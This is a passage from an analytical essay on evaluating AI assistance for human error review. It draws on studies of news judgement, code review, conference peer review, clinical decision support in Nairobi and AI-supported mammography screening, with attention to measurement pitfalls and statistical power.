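Even a brief effect could distort an experiment in which the same people work with and without help. Suppose reviewers find 60% of flaws alone and 70% with an assistant, but find only 54% alone if they have just been using it. Those who start alone will show a gain of 10 points, and those who start with the assistant will show a gain of 16. If half the reviewers start each way, the average is 13 points, which overstates the true gain by nearly a third. Randomising the order balances the effects of practice but doesn't remove this bias. Comparing only the first half of each person's session removes it but discards half the data.

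### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repeated help on a task much closer to error detection. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

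The chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. Any one of these sessions would have made it look very useful. But when people judged new items alone after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop came from people accepting fake items as real.

Whether people lost any lasting skill is less clear. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot could explain why they did worse at the end of a session. The study also had no group that worked without AI for the whole month, so people may have just become bored with the task.

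The size of the gains also calls for caution. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so the experiment measured the gain from good advice but not the harm from bad advice.

The measured gain from an assistant can also grow because people become less accurate before using it. Between the first and last sessions, the chatbot's measured benefit rose by 3.7 points while people's accuracy before using it fell by 6.8 points, so their accuracy with it must have fallen by about 3 points. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they show why experimenters should report both accuracies and not only the difference between them.

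The fact-checkers became more accurate over time and the news readers did not. The tasks and the people were different, so the reason is uncertain. One possibility is that many of the fact-checkers had practised judging without seeing a verdict, while the news readers always had a chatbot's answer.

An experiment could separate the effects of practice and help by using two sessions, some weeks apart, and four randomly chosen groups:

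| First session | Second session |
|---|---|
| Alone | Alone |
| Alone | With help |
| With help | Alone |
| With help | With help |

In the second session, comparing the two groups that work alone shows whether earlier help has made people worse at working without it. Comparing the second-session results of the two groups that worked alone in the first session shows whether the assistant still helps people who have practised. Such an experiment would need to be large, because by the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 77% to 71%, as in the second fractions trial, takes about 830 independent judgements in each group.

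## Test whether the gain holds in working review

In a laboratory experiment, researchers usually know where the errors are, many items are flawed, and participants have set aside time to look at the assistant's help. At work, nobody knows where most of the errors are, flaws may be rare, and reviewers are busy and can ignore the assistant.

Field studies also measure different things. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a successful case. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients without a doctor, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. An AI tool that checks her notes prompted her to examine his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

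Njeri accepted a suggestion, changed what she was doing and corrected an error that a specialist confirmed, and the boy probably avoided harm. Each of the first three outcomes can occur without the next. A programmer can agree with a comment and leave the code alone, or change code that was already correct. A reviewer can remove a real error that would never have hurt anyone. Software records accepted suggestions and edits automatically, so field reports mostly contain those. An expert has to confirm an error, and harm may take months to appear.

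### Comments that programmers act on

At OpenAI, an AI system reviews every code change that engineers propose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the system's comments. By October 2025, the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

The 52.7% shows that authors often took the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure how many errors they removed. Authors often had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, help make the change, so acting on a doubtful comment took them little effort. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer changes now need a later bug fix. This would be better evidence, but they give no figures and had no comparison group.

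Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code that Codex had written by itself, compared with 53% on code that people had written. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code. However, Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same errors, and those errors wouldn't show up in a count of comments.

Other studies of AI code reviewers use different measures. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, read developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, mainly counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved, which doesn't require changing any code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives the share of findings that the company's engineers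 marked as incorrect.

| Tool | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, out of those with a reply | 36.4% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Comments that people resolved or said they had dealt with | 71% |
| Anthropic's reviewer | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

The tools differ, but the table can't rank them because the figures depend so much on definitions. Developers replied to only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments. Their overall acceptance rate was about 3% if they ignored all the others, and about 94% if they silently agreed with them. Anthropic's figure has a similar problem, because an engineer who ignores a finding doesn't mark it as incorrect.

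### Feedback on 20,000 peer reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, ran a randomised trial of AI feedback on reviews of papers submitted for 2025 (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). About half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post suggestions for improving it, which only the reviewer and the organisers saw.

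The trial measured the quality of reviews, not the number of errors reviewers found in papers. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to add new criticisms, so it wasn't meant to point out flaws a reviewer had missed.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. By an AI model's count, they adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 17.5%. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But those reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the 89% doesn't apply to revised reviews in general.

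A few suggestions corrected reviewers' mistakes. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Such suggestions were rare because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the decisions were better, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

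### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Njeri used AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they can then carry on as before.

In early 2025, the clinic network Penda Health gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on almost 40,000 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

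The table covers the main study period, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
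| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

This is much closer to a count of confirmed errors than anything in the studies of code review and peer review. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. Such random disagreement usually makes a difference look smaller, so the true reductions may be larger.

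A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the records rather than the care, especially for history-taking, where a question the clinician asked but didn't write down looks like an omission.

The study also shows that an assistant helps little when people ignore it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in the group with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the control group, where the software generated alerts but didn't show them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

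In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, with an interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction, so a trial that stopped then would have shown no clear benefit for treatment.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit either. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not (*p* = 0.23). Only about 38% of patients responded. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%).

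### Better ratings without a clear benefit to patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial that tested whether nearly the same tool prevented harm. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms had not cleared up.

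Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

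Failures were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 146,000, even if each patient's result were independent.

As in the first study, experts gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had the tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement on narrower measures, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly (46% without the tool and 42% with it). Those comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out a benefit.

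The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's choice justified only 28% of the time. Some of the tool's potential benefit was apparently lost because clinicians did not act on good advice.

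### When flaws are rare

The clinics' notes contained many errors, but in other kinds of review almost every item is sound. Suppose 2% of items are flawed, and AI assistance raises the share of flawed items that reviewers catch from 40% to 60% and the share of sound items they wrongly flag from 5% to 8%.

| For every 1,000 items | Without help | With help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found (of 20) | 8 | 12 | +4 |
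| False alarms (of 980 sound items) | 49 | about 78 | about +29 |
| Right verdicts | 939 | about 914 | about −25 |

If 40% of the items were flawed, as in the first invented example, reviewers with the same help would find 80 more flaws and raise only 18 more false alarms.

Whether the help is worth having when flaws are rare depends on what a flaw costs and how long a report takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues propose showing a possible bug to a programmer only if the following is positive:

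P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In the example, AI help adds about 33 reports, of which 4 are correct, so P(correct) is about 12%. If each report takes 20 minutes to check and false alarms do no other harm, checking the extra reports takes about 11 hours, or 2.8 hours for each additional flaw. Reading the assistant's output also takes time. An extra minute on each of the 1,000 items adds almost 17 hours, which brings the total to about 7 hours for each additional flaw.

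Seven hours is worth spending to find a security hole that could expose customers' data, but not to find a typing error in an internal document. If the help instead saves a minute per item, it saves more time than the additional checking takes.

False alarms can also make reviewers stop paying attention. OpenAI therefore let its code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Penda relaxed its rules for red alerts after incomplete patient histories triggered the alerts too often in tests.

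### The effect on reviewers' time

AI help can slow reviewers down. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested a system at Meta that suggests code to resolve reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw these suggestions took over 5% longer. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers showed the suggestions only to the person who wrote the code.

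In the first AI Consult study, the median time clinicians spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, although the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool doesn't have to make visits much longer.

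The survey of developers by Newman and colleagues found that those who used AI for code review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. AI may still have saved them time, because the developers chose whether to use it, and those with the most to review may have used it more.

### Breast cancer screening

AI assistance can help people find more rare errors without raising more false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and helped them spot cancers.

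Screening has an advantage over most working review, because many missed cancers are later found. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (calculated) | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
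| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The AI therefore saved time and helped find more cancers, with no measurable increase in false alarms.

The evidence that AI-assisted screening prevented harm is weaker. It found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. ecancer says AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

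The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't show how much better an individual radiologist became with AI help. It also tested a system that analyses images, so the results may not carry over to assistants that check code or text.

### Counting errors without an answer key

Most workplaces have no equivalent of interval cancers, so experts have to look for the errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an AI checker on published AI papers, examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 of them, and confirmed 263 (83%). Checking flagged items measures false alarms but not missed mistakes, so they also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of those.

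To compare reviewers with and without help, experts would also need to check a random sample of the work that nobody flagged. This takes many checks when flaws are rare. If 2% of items are flawed, experts would have to check about 4,750 items in each condition to find the 95 flawed ones needed to detect a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 60%.

Using AI to count the errors is cheaper than using physicians, but it can exaggerate the gain. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the clinic visits, AI Consult appeared to reduce treatment errors by 22%, compared with 13% when physicians rated them. They suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that an AI would rate well.
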